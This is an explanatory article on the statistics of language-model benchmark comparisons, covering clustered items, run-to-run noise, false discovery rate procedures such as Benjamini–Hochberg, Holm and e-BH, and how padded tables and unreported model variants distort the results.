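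| Claim | z, resampling items | z, resampling subjects | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 2.61 | 2.53 | 0.005 → 0.006 |
| Third place | 1.81 | 1.61 | 0.035 → 0.054 |

The top claim barely changed, but the third-place claim no longer passed at 0.05. The third-place result is borderline, since a direct estimate from the resampled data gave a p-value of 0.0497 instead of 0.054. The check covered only one source of dependence, and Yang and Chen note that it ignores possible shared templates in GSM8K, another of the six benchmarks.

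Whether subjects should count as clusters depends on the claim. If a laboratory claims its model is better on further questions from the same 14 subjects, in the same proportions, the subjects are fixed and the ordinary paired formula is adequate. If it claims the model has better general knowledge, the 14 subjects are a sample from many possible ones and should count as clusters. A lead that comes mostly from law and chemistry is then weaker evidence than an equal lead spread evenly across subjects.

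An experiment by Qiu with MATH-500, a set of competition problems, shows how much this choice matters. When each simulated benchmark took its problems from 12 of the 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time. When every simulated benchmark had the same mix of subjects and difficulty, they contained it 99% of the time. The choice is clearer for passages, templates and translations, because hardly anyone wants to know how a model does on the particular ones in a benchmark.

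### Why controlling the FDR does not repair a bad p-value

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses only the p-values. If a laboratory ignores clusters when computing them, and its 500 items contain only as much information as 100 independent items, the procedure cannot correct the error, which then affects which claims are accepted.

Ignoring dependence between items inflates the false positive rate by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. Suppose a laboratory tests 15 independent comparisons, none of which reflects a real gain, and ignores a design effect of 1.9 on every benchmark. At a threshold of 0.05, a comparison passes 12% of the time, a little over twice the intended rate. At the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033, it passes 2.5% of the time, more than seven times the intended rate, and the probability that at least one of the 15 passes is 31%. BH at 5% accepts every claim that the Bonferroni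 correction accepts, so its false discovery rate is also at least 31%.

The laboratory has to account for dependence between items when it computes each p-value, before it applies an FDR procedure. Dependence between whole comparisons, such as those on two benchmarks that test the same skill, affects which FDR procedure to use.

Biased scoring can also produce a false gain. Some benchmarks use a language model to grade answers, and if that judge slightly prefers one system's style, adding more items makes the false gain look more certain. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that tests on raw judge scores produced too many false positives. For many numerical measures of agreement between the judge and human raters, the risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect. Arawjo's remedy is to have people grade a sample of the answers and use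 those grades to estimate and subtract the judge's bias.

### Small benchmarks

Computing a p-value from a standard error relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. Some benchmarks are too small for this approximation to work well. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the approximation on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. For each size, they drew 100 true accuracies at random, generated 200 sets of results from each, and counted how often an interval contained the true accuracy.

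With 100 items, the standard 95% interval for one model's accuracy contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller benchmarks. If a model gets every item right, its estimated standard error is zero and its interval is a single point. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed items, also performed poorly. For a single model, the Wilson interval (an adjusted formula for proportions) and a simple Bayesian interval worked well. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons and clustered items, the central limit theorem formulas for those cases also failed on small benchmarks, and only Bayesian intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

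For a benchmark with 100 or more items, this problem is usually less serious than clustering. An interval that misses 7.5% of the time instead of 5% is a small error compared with the false-positive rates of 12% or 23% in the table above. Arawjo reports that a Bayesian alternative for paired right-or-wrong scores deteriorates beyond about 125 items. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items, the number of problems in one AIME mathematics exam.

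The exact sign test avoids the normal approximation for paired items, but it cannot reach significance when the two systems disagree on too few items. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that a two-sided test at 0.05 needs at least six disagreements, all in one direction. On a benchmark of 60 tasks, the new system must therefore lead by at least 10 percentage points to pass. A one-sided test needs five such disagreements, or a lead of 8.3 points.

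Uncertainty is hard to estimate from few clusters, even when they contain many items. Qiu tried to estimate it by resampling whole templates or repositories. With ten templates, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. With 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories, they did so 53% of the time, and with all 40 tasks from one repository they never did, because there was only one cluster to resample. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% when Qiu instead multiplied the width of the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect, using a ρ estimated from separate problems or from earlier SWE-bench submissions. Three earlier submissions predicted the spread of a typical new submission's score nearly as well as ten did. These results again concern single scores, so a laboratory testing a gain would need to estimate ρ from earlier differences between models.

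### Separating run-to-run noise from item sampling

Because a model's answers vary between runs, some of the 100 disagreements in the example would also occur between two runs of a single model. The variance of a measured gain has two parts:

variance = (ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K) / n

Here ω² is the variance of the true differences across items, σ²_A and σ²_B are the two models' average run-to-run variances on an item, and K is the number of runs per model. More runs reduce only the σ² terms, while more items reduce all the terms, including ω².

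Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise from item sampling and from run-to-run variation for many pairs of models, and found that run-to-run noise was usually larger. On MATH-500, the standard error from item sampling was typically less than half of that from run-to-run variation. Averaging over runs can therefore reduce the total standard error substantially. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for a two-sided p-value of 0.05 if they are compared by total scores. Pairing their results by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

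Suppose that in the example with 100 disagreements, the item-sampling part of the standard error is half the size of the run-to-run part. Ten runs per model would reduce the total from 2.0 points to 1.06. If the average gain stayed at 2 points, p would fall from 0.16 to about 0.03. Even unlimited runs would not reduce the standard error below 0.89 points.

One way to misuse repeated runs is to count every answer as an independent item. Suppose two models disagree on 20 items, with one right on 15 and the other on 5, and each model repeats its answers on all five runs. The extra runs add no information, but the pooled count is 75 to 25, and the sign test's p-value drops from 0.021 to less than one in a million. Repeated answers to one item form a cluster, so a laboratory should average them before computing the standard error across items. Chandrahas built clustered standard errors into evaluation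 software partly to prevent this mistake.

The other misuse is to rerun the whole benchmark several times and report the spread of the total scores as the error bar. This spread omits the variation that comes from the choice of items, so it suits only a claim about those exact items. Wang criticizes the published confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench on these grounds. Training curves have the same weakness, because every point uses the same items. One model can stay ahead of another throughout training simply because the benchmark contains more of the items that are easy for it.

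Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Lowering it changes the model's behavior and may turn run-to-run noise into item noise, which averaging over runs cannot remove. For example, if a model's probability of being right on a true-or-false test is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items, then at zero temperature it is always right on half of the items and always wrong on the rest. The variance that remains after unlimited runs is three times as large as at the original temperature.

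### The smallest gain a benchmark can detect

A laboratory can estimate before it runs a benchmark whether the test is worth running. For a one-sided test at 0.05 to have 80% power, the true gain must be about 2.49 standard errors. (The 2.49 is the sum of 1.645, the threshold, and 0.84, the margin needed to clear it 80% of the time. Miller and Kotawala use two-sided tests, for which the figure is 2.80.) With one run per model, the variance of the differences is roughly the share of items on which the models disagree, so:

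smallest detectable gain ≈ 2.49 · √(share of disagreements · design effect / n)

| Items | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement | 20%, in clusters of ten with ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.9 points | 11.1 points | 15.3 points |
| 500 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| 2,000 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The first row is somewhat optimistic, because the normal approximation is rough for so few disagreements. Halving the detectable gain requires four times as many items. Even in the most favorable case, where the new system never fails on an item its predecessor solved, detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power in a two-sided test requires about 400 tasks, according to the figures in *Consistency Is Not Correction*.

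Results from public leaderboards broadly match the table. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons, on benchmarks with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 items, all seven gaps of 2 points or less were unresolved, as were four of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 gaps above 5 points were resolved. Kotawala also warns about a common shortcut for planning such tests. Several standard calculators give the number of items per group for an unpaired test, and multiplying that number by one minus the correlation gives about half the items a paired test needs. In one worked example, the shortcut gave 515 items when the correct number was 1,028.

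If the disagreement rate is unknown in advance, Wang offers the rule of thumb that the variance of the difference between two models is often close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of them. For GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, this gives a standard error of about 4.2 points for one run per model. The smallest detectable gain is then about 10 points, compared with 15 from the cruder unpaired calculation, and the p-value of the 1.4-point lead is 0.37 instead of 0.41.

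Averaging over runs would help further, but if item sampling accounts for a fifth of the variance, as in the earlier example, even unlimited runs on those 113 tasks could not reliably detect a gain below about 4.6 points. DeepSWE would still need about 1,200 independent tasks to detect a real gain of 1.4 points with 80% power.

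## Applying false discovery rate control to a table of results

Once a laboratory has fixed its family of comparisons and computed a valid p-value for each, controlling the false discovery rate takes little more than sorting and multiplication. Suppose it compares a new model with its predecessor on ten benchmarks and gets these one-sided p-values: 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.024, 0.031, 0.044, 0.20, 0.41 and 0.73. Seven are below 0.05, but the laboratory can claim seven, five, two or one of the gains depending on the rule it uses.

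### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure step by step

To apply BH to m comparisons with an FDR limit of q, the laboratory does the following:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank i the threshold i·q/m.
3. Find the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Accept the claim at that rank and every claim with a smaller p-value.

With ten comparisons and q = 0.05, the thresholds rise in steps of 0.005. The table also gives the thresholds for the Holm procedure, a refinement of the Bonferroni correction that controls the family-wise error rate at the same level.

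| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | BH threshold, q = 0.05 | BH threshold, q = 0.10 | Lowest q at which BH accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.06 | 0.052 |
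| 7 | 0.044 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.07 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.41 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

At q = 0.05, BH accepts five claims. The sixth p-value exceeds its threshold by 0.001, and the later ones exceed theirs by more. BH accepts every claim up to the last rank that passes. If the fourth p-value were 0.022, it would exceed its threshold of 0.020, but BH would still accept the claim because the fifth passes.

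The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.005 and accepts two claims. Holm starts at 0.005, relaxes the threshold after each success and stops at the first failure. Here the first failure is at the third rank, so Holm also accepts two. BH at q = 0.10 accepts seven, the same seven that pass without correction, but unlike uncorrected testing, it limits the average share of accepted claims that are false.

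On a small benchmark, the lowest thresholds may be impossible to meet. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* (2015), a set of MIT course notes, points out that some tests have a smallest possible p-value, and that a Bonferroni threshold below it makes rejection impossible. With the exact sign test, a threshold of 0.005 requires at least eight items on which the two models disagree, all won by the new one. BH is less strict if other comparisons have low p-values. At its fifth threshold, 0.025, six such items are enough.

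### Why the thresholds rise with rank

If none of the ten gains were real, the expected number of p-values at or below 0.024 would be 10 × 0.024 = 0.24, which is 4.8% of the five that the table has in that range. At a cutoff of 0.031, the expected number is 0.31, or 5.2% of six. BH in effect uses the highest cutoff at which this percentage is within the limit.

The cutoff depends on the data, so this is not yet a proof. The full argument, which the MIT notes set out, looks at what one comparison without a real gain contributes to the false share. If BH accepts k claims, a false one among them contributes 1/k. To be one of the k, it needs a p-value at or below kq/m, and by luck alone that happens with probability kq/m. The k cancels:

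(1/k) · (kq/m) = q/m

A longer list has a looser p-value threshold, but each error makes up a smaller share of it. If the tests are independent, these two effects cancel exactly, because the other p-values alone determine how long the list will be if a given comparison is on it. Each of the m₀ comparisons with no real gain therefore contributes q/m to the FDR, for a total of m₀·q/m.

The limit q on the false discovery rate applies to the list as a whole, and the claims added last are usually the weakest. Raising q from 0.05 to 0.10 adds the claims with p-values of 0.031 and 0.044. Chance alone would produce, on average, up to 10 × 0.020 = 0.2 p-values between 0.024 and 0.044, so the estimated error rate is about 10% for those two claims, compared with 6.3% for all seven.

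### q-values and Storey's estimate

The last column is a simple version of the q-value, which is the lowest FDR limit at which a procedure would accept a claim. The claim with p = 0.024 has a q-value of 0.048, so a laboratory must tolerate an FDR of 4.8% to accept it together with the four stronger claims. The 4.8% applies to the five claims as a group and is not the probability that this one is false.

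These q-values allow for the possibility that none of the ten gains is real. If five are real, the actual FDR of BH at q = 0.05 is 2.5%, so the procedure is stricter than necessary. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (2024) describes the statistician John Storey's remedy of estimating π₀, the share of comparisons with no real gain, and relaxing the thresholds accordingly.

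The proportion of comparisons with no real gain, π₀, can be estimated from the large p-values. Without a real gain, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of such p-values are above 0.5. Real gains rarely produce one that high. Doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates the number of comparisons with no real gain. In the example, only one of the ten p-values (0.73) is above 0.5, so an estimated two comparisons have no real gain, and the estimate of π₀ is 0.2.

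Multiplying the q-values by 0.2 reduces the seventh from 0.063 to 0.013 and the eighth from 0.25 to 0.05, so the eighth comparison, with p = 0.20, now passes at an FDR limit of 5%. Two comparisons with no gain would produce an average of 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 p-values this low, which is 5% of the eight that pass. Even so, few readers would accept a gain when chance alone would produce one this large one time in five. A more cautious version of the estimate adds one to the count of large p-values, which raises π₀ to 0.4, and seven claims pass.

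Ten p-values give a very imprecise estimate of π₀. If five of ten independent comparisons truly have no gain, the simple estimate has a standard deviation of 0.22 around the true value of 0.5. One time in 32 the estimate is zero, and every claim then passes. With 1,000 comparisons the standard deviation would be about 0.02, so Storey's method suits genomics much better than a release table.

Storey also defined the q-value using the positive false discovery rate, which averages the proportion of false discoveries over only those repetitions in which at least one result passes. Benjamini and Hochberg had rejected this rate as impossible to control. Storey and Tibshirani (2001), in *Estimating the positive False Discovery Rate Under Dependence*, aim to estimate it from the data instead, and apply their method to gene measurements.

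### Comparisons that share a model

The proof above assumes independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, observe that dependent tests are more common in practice. One of their examples is a trial of a bone drug that measured 18 outcomes in the same patients. Six differences are significant at 0.05 without correction, two with the Bonferroni correction, and four with BH.

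A table that compares one new model with one old model on ten separate benchmarks may be close to independent, because each benchmark has its own items. Dependence arises when comparisons share items, a model or a training run. Suppose several models answer the same items, their scores have equal variances, and every pair of models is equally correlated. The correlation between two measured leads then depends only on which models they share:

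| First lead | Second lead | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | B over C | +0.5 |
| A over B | B over C | −0.5 |
| A over B | C over D | 0 |

In the first row, C is a common baseline. If the benchmark happens to contain items that are unusually hard for C, both A and B look better than they are. In the second row, if B scores low by chance, A's lead over B grows and B's lead over C shrinks.

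Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that BH still keeps the FDR at or below m₀·q/m under a condition called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, when a comparison with no real gain comes out more favorably, favorable results in the other comparisons must not become less likely. Formally, let X be the list of test statistics. A set D of possible lists is increasing if raising any entry of a list in D always gives another list in D. PRDS requires that, for every comparison i with no real gain and every increasing set D, P(X ∈ D | Xᵢ = x) never falls as x rises.

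Positive dependence is enough because the proof weights each false positive by 1/k, where k is the number of comparisons that pass. When one comparison passes by luck, others tend to pass too, so k is larger and the error counts for less. This is also why BH tends to be conservative when the positive dependence is strong, as *Multiple testing* (2026) notes.

For one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, the condition holds if the statistic for each comparison with no real gain has a correlation of zero or more with every other statistic. When that statistic is higher, the expected values of the others rise in proportion to their correlations with it, or stay the same, and their spread does not change. The condition allows negative correlations between comparisons with real gains.

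Several variants tested against one baseline usually meet this requirement, because they share the baseline's error. Benjamini and Yekutieli list comparisons of many treatments with a single control among the main uses of their theorem. In a medical trial with separate groups of patients, the correlation between these comparisons is always positive, but there can be exceptions when variants are tested on the same benchmark items. If one variant trades accuracy on short problems for accuracy on long ones, and another does the reverse, a benchmark with unusually many long problems raises the first variant's score and lowers the second's. A laboratory can check for this by correlating the item-by-item differences of each pair of comparisons. Variants fine-tuned from one base model will often show a positive correlation, since they tend to succeed on the same items.

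Two scores computed from the same answers can also move in opposite directions. A model that happens to guess more often in one run may get more questions right but make more false statements, which raises its accuracy and lowers its score for avoiding errors.

A table of all pairs of models may not meet the condition, because it contains pairs of comparisons like the one in the second row of the table. BH may still work there, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the known violations are mild. Benjamini and Yekutieli cite a result for two negatively correlated normal statistics with no real effects, where the error rate exceeds its limit very slightly. They call the distribution that produces the largest possible excess "quite bizarre".

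Arawjo provides more direct evidence from simulated comparisons of all pairs among 3 to 20 systems scored on the same items. When the systems were all equal, BH at 5% led to at least one false claim in 2.5% to 3.5% of the simulated tables, depending on the type of score. With no real differences, that percentage is also the FDR. But simulations cannot cover every case, and Kotawala leaves positive dependence in leaderboards with overlapping models to future work.

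### Guarantees under any dependence

Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version of BH that is valid under any dependence between the tests. It replaces q with q divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For ten comparisons the divisor is 2.93, so the thresholds for q = 0.05 rise in steps of 0.0017 instead of 0.005. The second p-value in the example, 0.004, is above its new threshold of 0.0034, and only one claim passes. The divisor is 4.39 for the 45 pairs among ten models and 5.19 for 100 comparisons. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) says the correction usually leads to "substantial conservatism and diminished power".

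The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure is often a poor choice for a short table. The Bonferroni and Holm procedures also need no assumption about dependence, they give the stronger family-wise guarantee, and in the example they accept two claims, while Benjamini–Yekutieli accepts one. The Benjamini–Yekutieli thresholds exceed the Bonferroni threshold only from the third rank with ten comparisons, and only from the fifth with 45. The procedure is worth considering for long tables with many strong results.

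Another approach replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the payoff of a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds, so a large value is evidence of a real gain. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) develops a procedure called e-BH, which accepts the k comparisons with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all k e-values are at least m/(kq). With m = 10 comparisons and q = 0.05, accepting one claim requires an e-value of at least 200, and accepting five requires each to have an e-value of at least 40.

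The proof starts from the fact that each of the k accepted comparisons has an e-value of at least m/(kq), so its contribution of 1/k to the false share is at most q/m times its e-value. Without a real gain, the e-value averages at most 1, so the contribution averages at most q/m. This bound holds however the comparisons depend on one another. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives this as the main advantage over BH, since positive dependence is often hard to verify.

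Using e-BH again reduces power. A common type of e-value is a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the data under a specific gain by their probability under no gain. For a normally distributed statistic with p = 0.001, this ratio is at most about 118, even if the laboratory chooses the specific gain after seeing the data, which is not allowed. For p = 0.004, the maximum is 34. With e-values of this type, e-BH at q = 0.05 would accept none of the ten claims.

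E-values are more useful when people look at results repeatedly, as they do with public leaderboards. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs. For each ordered pair of models, their method tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets, on each item, that the first model will outscore the second. If the first model is no better, the gambler's wealth is unlikely ever to become large, however often somebody checks it. The method allows any dependence between the models' scores.

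*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to repeated runs of a fixed benchmark. With ten models on GSM8K, the method established the direction of 41 of the 45 pairwise differences after two complete runs. Those claims apply only to the items in the benchmark. Both methods limit the probability of making even one false claim, so they are alternatives to Holm more than to BH.

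Kotawala found that continuous checking roughly doubled the number of questions needed on MMLU-Pro. With continuous checking, the fifth-ranked model's lead over the sixth no longer counted as resolved, even when all questions were treated as independent.

*An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* gives a version of BH for p-values that arrive one at a time, as they would if a family consisted of all the gains reported on one benchmark in a year. This version controls the FDR under the same positive-dependence condition. The paper also gives a version that uses Storey's estimate, but proves that it controls the FDR only for independent tests.

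### The FDR is an average over repetitions

The guarantee still holds when the p-values are positively dependent, but the errors can then occur all at once. The MIT notes give an extreme example in which no gain is real and all the p-values are identical. A laboratory would come close to this if it compared ten almost identical checkpoints of one model (copies saved moments apart in training) with the same baseline on the same items.

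If the common p-value is at or below 0.05, the last of the ten meets its threshold of 0.05, and BH accepts all ten claims. If it is above 0.05, BH accepts none. The table therefore contains ten false claims 5% of the time and none otherwise, so the FDR is exactly 5%, which meets BH's guarantee. The average number of false claims is 0.5 per table, and with 100 comparisons it would be 5. If the tests were independent, the average would be at most about 0.1 for a table of any length. The notes therefore advise users of BH to guard against excessive correlation and to check the positive-dependence condition.

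The problem remains even when some of the gains in the table are real. Suppose five of the ten gains are real and always pass, while the other five comparisons have no gain and share one p-value. In 19 tables out of 20, every accepted claim is true. In the other one, BH accepts all ten claims, and half of them are false. The FDR is the average over all 20 tables, 2.5%, although no single table has that share of false claims.

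Storey's estimate makes this much worse. With ten identical p-values and no real gains, either none of the p-values are above 0.5 or all ten are. When none are, even the cautious version estimates π₀ at only 0.2, so all ten false claims pass if the common p-value is at or below 0.25. This happens 25% of the time, five times as often as under ordinary BH.

### Padding a table with easy wins

Easy wins can help weak claims pass. Suppose the laboratory in the example adds twenty benchmarks on which the predecessor scored very poorly, each with p = 0.0001. These take the first 20 ranks in a family that now has 30 comparisons. The claim with p = 0.044 moves from rank 7 of 10 to rank 27 of 30, and its threshold rises from 0.035 to 27 × 0.05/30 = 0.045. All seven of the original claims now pass at q = 0.05, although the evidence for them has not changed.

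The statisticians Helmut Finner and Markus Roters drew attention to this weakness in 2001. Adding one easy win is enough for the sixth claim to pass, and adding fifteen is enough for the seventh. As more easy wins are added, the thresholds for the original comparisons approach 0.05, so in the limit BH does not correct them at all.

Padding has different effects under other rules. With the Bonferroni correction, it lowers the threshold from 0.005 to 0.0017, and only one of the original claims still passes. It doesn't change Holm's results for the original claims, because after accepting the twenty easy wins, Holm tests the remaining ten p-values exactly as before and accepts the same two.

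BH also penalizes a laboratory that adds comparisons in which it expects no improvement. If the laboratory had instead reported ten more benchmarks on which the new model showed no improvement, with p-values above 0.5, the thresholds would halve and BH would accept two claims rather than five. A rule based on BH therefore gives laboratories a reason to include old benchmarks that every new model beats and to leave out difficult ones. Fixing the list in advance stops laboratories from choosing comparisons after seeing the results, but they can still choose ones whose outcome they can predict.

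### Highlighting some of the accepted claims

Padding works because the FDR limit applies to the whole list of accepted claims, and part of that list can have a much higher error rate. Suppose that none of the ten original comparisons reflects a real gain, the twenty easy wins are all real, and the tests are independent. The FDR for the whole table is then 10/30 × 5%, or 1.7%. But at least one of the ten original comparisons passes in about 30% of repetitions, and any that pass are false, so the FDR within that group is about 30%.

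Readers and journalists make such selections all the time. They pick surprising results, which were also the least likely to be true before the test, over predictable ones such as a new model beating an obsolete model. If a laboratory accepts 40 claims and two are false, the table is within its 5% limit, but both false claims could easily be among the four that journalists report.

Highlighting claims by the strength of their evidence is safer. Keeping only the claims that also pass at q = 0.01 is the same as running BH with that stricter limit, so the stricter guarantee applies to the shorter list. A laboratory that knows which group of results it will emphasize can define that group as a separate family before it sees the scores.

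Unlike a false discovery rate guarantee, a family-wise guarantee carries over to every subset of the results. If there is a 95% chance that the full list contains no false claim, the chance is at least as high for any part of it, however that part was chosen. A laboratory that wants to feature individual results from a table therefore has a good reason to use Holm for them, even if it uses BH for the table.

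### What corrections change in model comparisons

Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs for a difference at the 0.05 level. At least one pair showed a false difference in 19% of 2,000 simulated evaluations, compared with the 26% expected if the six tests were independent. The Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4.2%.

The gap between 26% and 19% arises because the tests are correlated. Mandujano Reyes describes the correlation as positive, but some of the six differences are negatively correlated, such as A's lead over B and B's lead over C. In two-sided tests, correlation of either sign makes the errors coincide more often, so fewer evaluations contain any. Even so, nearly one evaluation in five would have produced a false positive.

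Kotawala's 40 comparisons among small open models show which gaps a correction affects. (A resolved gap meets a stricter standard than significance.)

| Gap | Pairs | Unresolved without correction | Unresolved with Bonferroni or Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points or less | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 40 | 11 | 14 |

Kotawala describes BH as less conservative because no gap above 5 points loses significance under it. But the table uses a different standard, under which one of these large gaps becomes unresolved. That gap is about 3.5 times its standard error, which exceeds the Bonferroni cutoff for significance of about 3.2, so all 23 large gaps remain significant under Bonferroni too. The choice of rule can affect significance only for the smaller gaps. Among the nine neighboring pairs on MMLU-Pro, correcting for multiple comparisons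 changed no verdicts, whereas clustering the questions by subject did.

Arawjo used simulations to measure how much power BH adds. Each simulated table had one truly best system, and power was how often the tests found that system significantly different from every other. The real data came from benchmark results for sets of three or five models.

| Scores | BH | Holm | Shaffer |
|---|---|---|---|
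| Simulated, right or wrong | 26.0% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
| Simulated, continuous | 45.5% | 40.5% | 41.6% |
| Simulated, ratings from 1 to 5 | 44.4% | 39.4% | 40.5% |
| Real, right or wrong | 15.3% | 13.4% | 15.1% |

BH identified the best system 4 to 5 percentage points more often than Holm in the simulated data and 2 points more often in the real data. However, BH does not control the error rate for a selected claim such as naming a single winner, and Arawjo includes it only for reference.

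Shaffer's procedure, in the last column, keeps the family-wise guarantee and gains power by using the logical constraints among the comparisons. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, so when one pair among three models differs, at most one of the other two pairs can be equal. After accepting the first claimed difference, Shaffer's procedure can therefore test the second at 0.05, while Holm uses 0.025. On the real data, this recovers nearly all of BH's advantage.

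*Multiple testing* says that BH can be much more powerful than family-wise methods when there are many comparisons and a substantial proportion of the effects are real. A laboratory that screens hundreds of training changes and expects a fair number to work is in that position. One that compares five models on a single benchmark can use Shaffer's procedure and lose very little power.

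## Allowing for model variants and runs that were never reported

To apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a reader needs to know how many comparisons the laboratory made. Papers and release posts seldom give this number. Laboratories often leave out comparisons that went badly, or score several versions of a model and publish only the best. Hidden variants are the model versions, prompts and runs that a laboratory scored but did not report. A reader can make assumptions about them, or calculate how many there would have to be for luck to explain a gain.

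### BH on a filtered table

If the laboratory with ten p-values submits only the seven below 0.05, and a journal applies BH at 5%, the family seems to have seven members and the last threshold is 7 × 0.05/7 = 0.05. The seventh p-value, 0.044, meets that threshold, so BH accepts all seven claims instead of the five it would accept from the full list. Whenever somebody removes the results above 0.05 from a list, the largest remaining p-value meets the last threshold, so BH at 5% accepts every remaining claim, just as the uncorrected 0.05 threshold would.

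The journal doesn't need the three missing p-values to fix this. No p-value above 0.05 can pass BH at 5%, so it is enough to know that there were three. The verdict on the same seven results depends heavily on the total:

| Comparisons the laboratory made | Claims BH accepts |
|---|---|
| 7 | 7 |
| 8 or 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 11 | 4 |
| 12 | 3 |
| 13 to 25 | 2 |
| 26 to 50 | 1 |
| 51 or more | 0 |

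*Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* gives a similar rule for groups of benchmarks. If a laboratory tests m families and presents k of them, it should run its testing procedure within each presented family at level kq/m. A laboratory that presents four of twenty benchmark suites would therefore use 1% instead of 5%. This keeps the average error rate over the presented families at or below q if the families are independent and the selection rule is simple, but the calculation again requires the total, m.

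If nobody discloses the total, a reader can divide each p-value by 0.05. Without a real gain, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so those that survive the filter are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. Dividing by 0.05 stretches that range back to 0 to 1. The seven p-values become 0.02, 0.08, 0.24, 0.36, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.88. Only the first is still below 0.05, and it fails BH, whose first threshold for seven comparisons is 0.007. (The division corrects only for the filter. As *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) explains, the usual next step is to choose a multiple-testing rule for the adjusted p-values.)

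Dividing the p-values by 0.05 before applying BH accepts the same claims as applying BH to 140 comparisons, the number of useless changes that would produce seven significant results by luck, on average. The laboratory may therefore lose all five of the claims it would have kept by reporting its three failures.

Strong results can remain significant after the division. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) applied it to psychology experiments that had original p-values below 0.05 and that other teams had repeated. After division, 39 of the original results were still significant, compared with 34 of the repeat experiments.

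The correction has several conditions:

- **The filter must depend only on the threshold.** *Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment* (2019) assumes that every significant result had the same chance of publication, whatever its exact p-value. If authors report mainly results below 0.01, dividing by 0.05 corrects too little.
- **Systems that are truly worse must not produce an excess of very small p-values.** That paper points out that, for one-sided null hypotheses, the division is not automatically valid when the true effect is below zero. It is valid for normally distributed scores, because a worse system's p-values are then even rarer near 0 than near 0.05.
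- **The p-values must be able to take nearly any value.** If two models disagree on only six items, the sign test's sole result below 0.05 is 0.016, for six wins out of six. Dividing gives 0.31, but every result that passed the filter would have had this value, so the correct answer is 1.
- **The comparisons must be independent, or positively dependent in the way that BH requires.**

It also assumes that each p-value was valid before the filter. That is false if the laboratory tried several variants of the model on each benchmark and kept the best.

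### Picking the best of several variants

Suppose a laboratory scores k variants, none of which is better than the comparator, and publishes the one with the highest score. If the k comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one passes at 0.05 is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. This is 14% for three variants, 40% for ten and 75% for 27.

The figure of 27 comes from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, who studied Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They found that some companies could test many variants there privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

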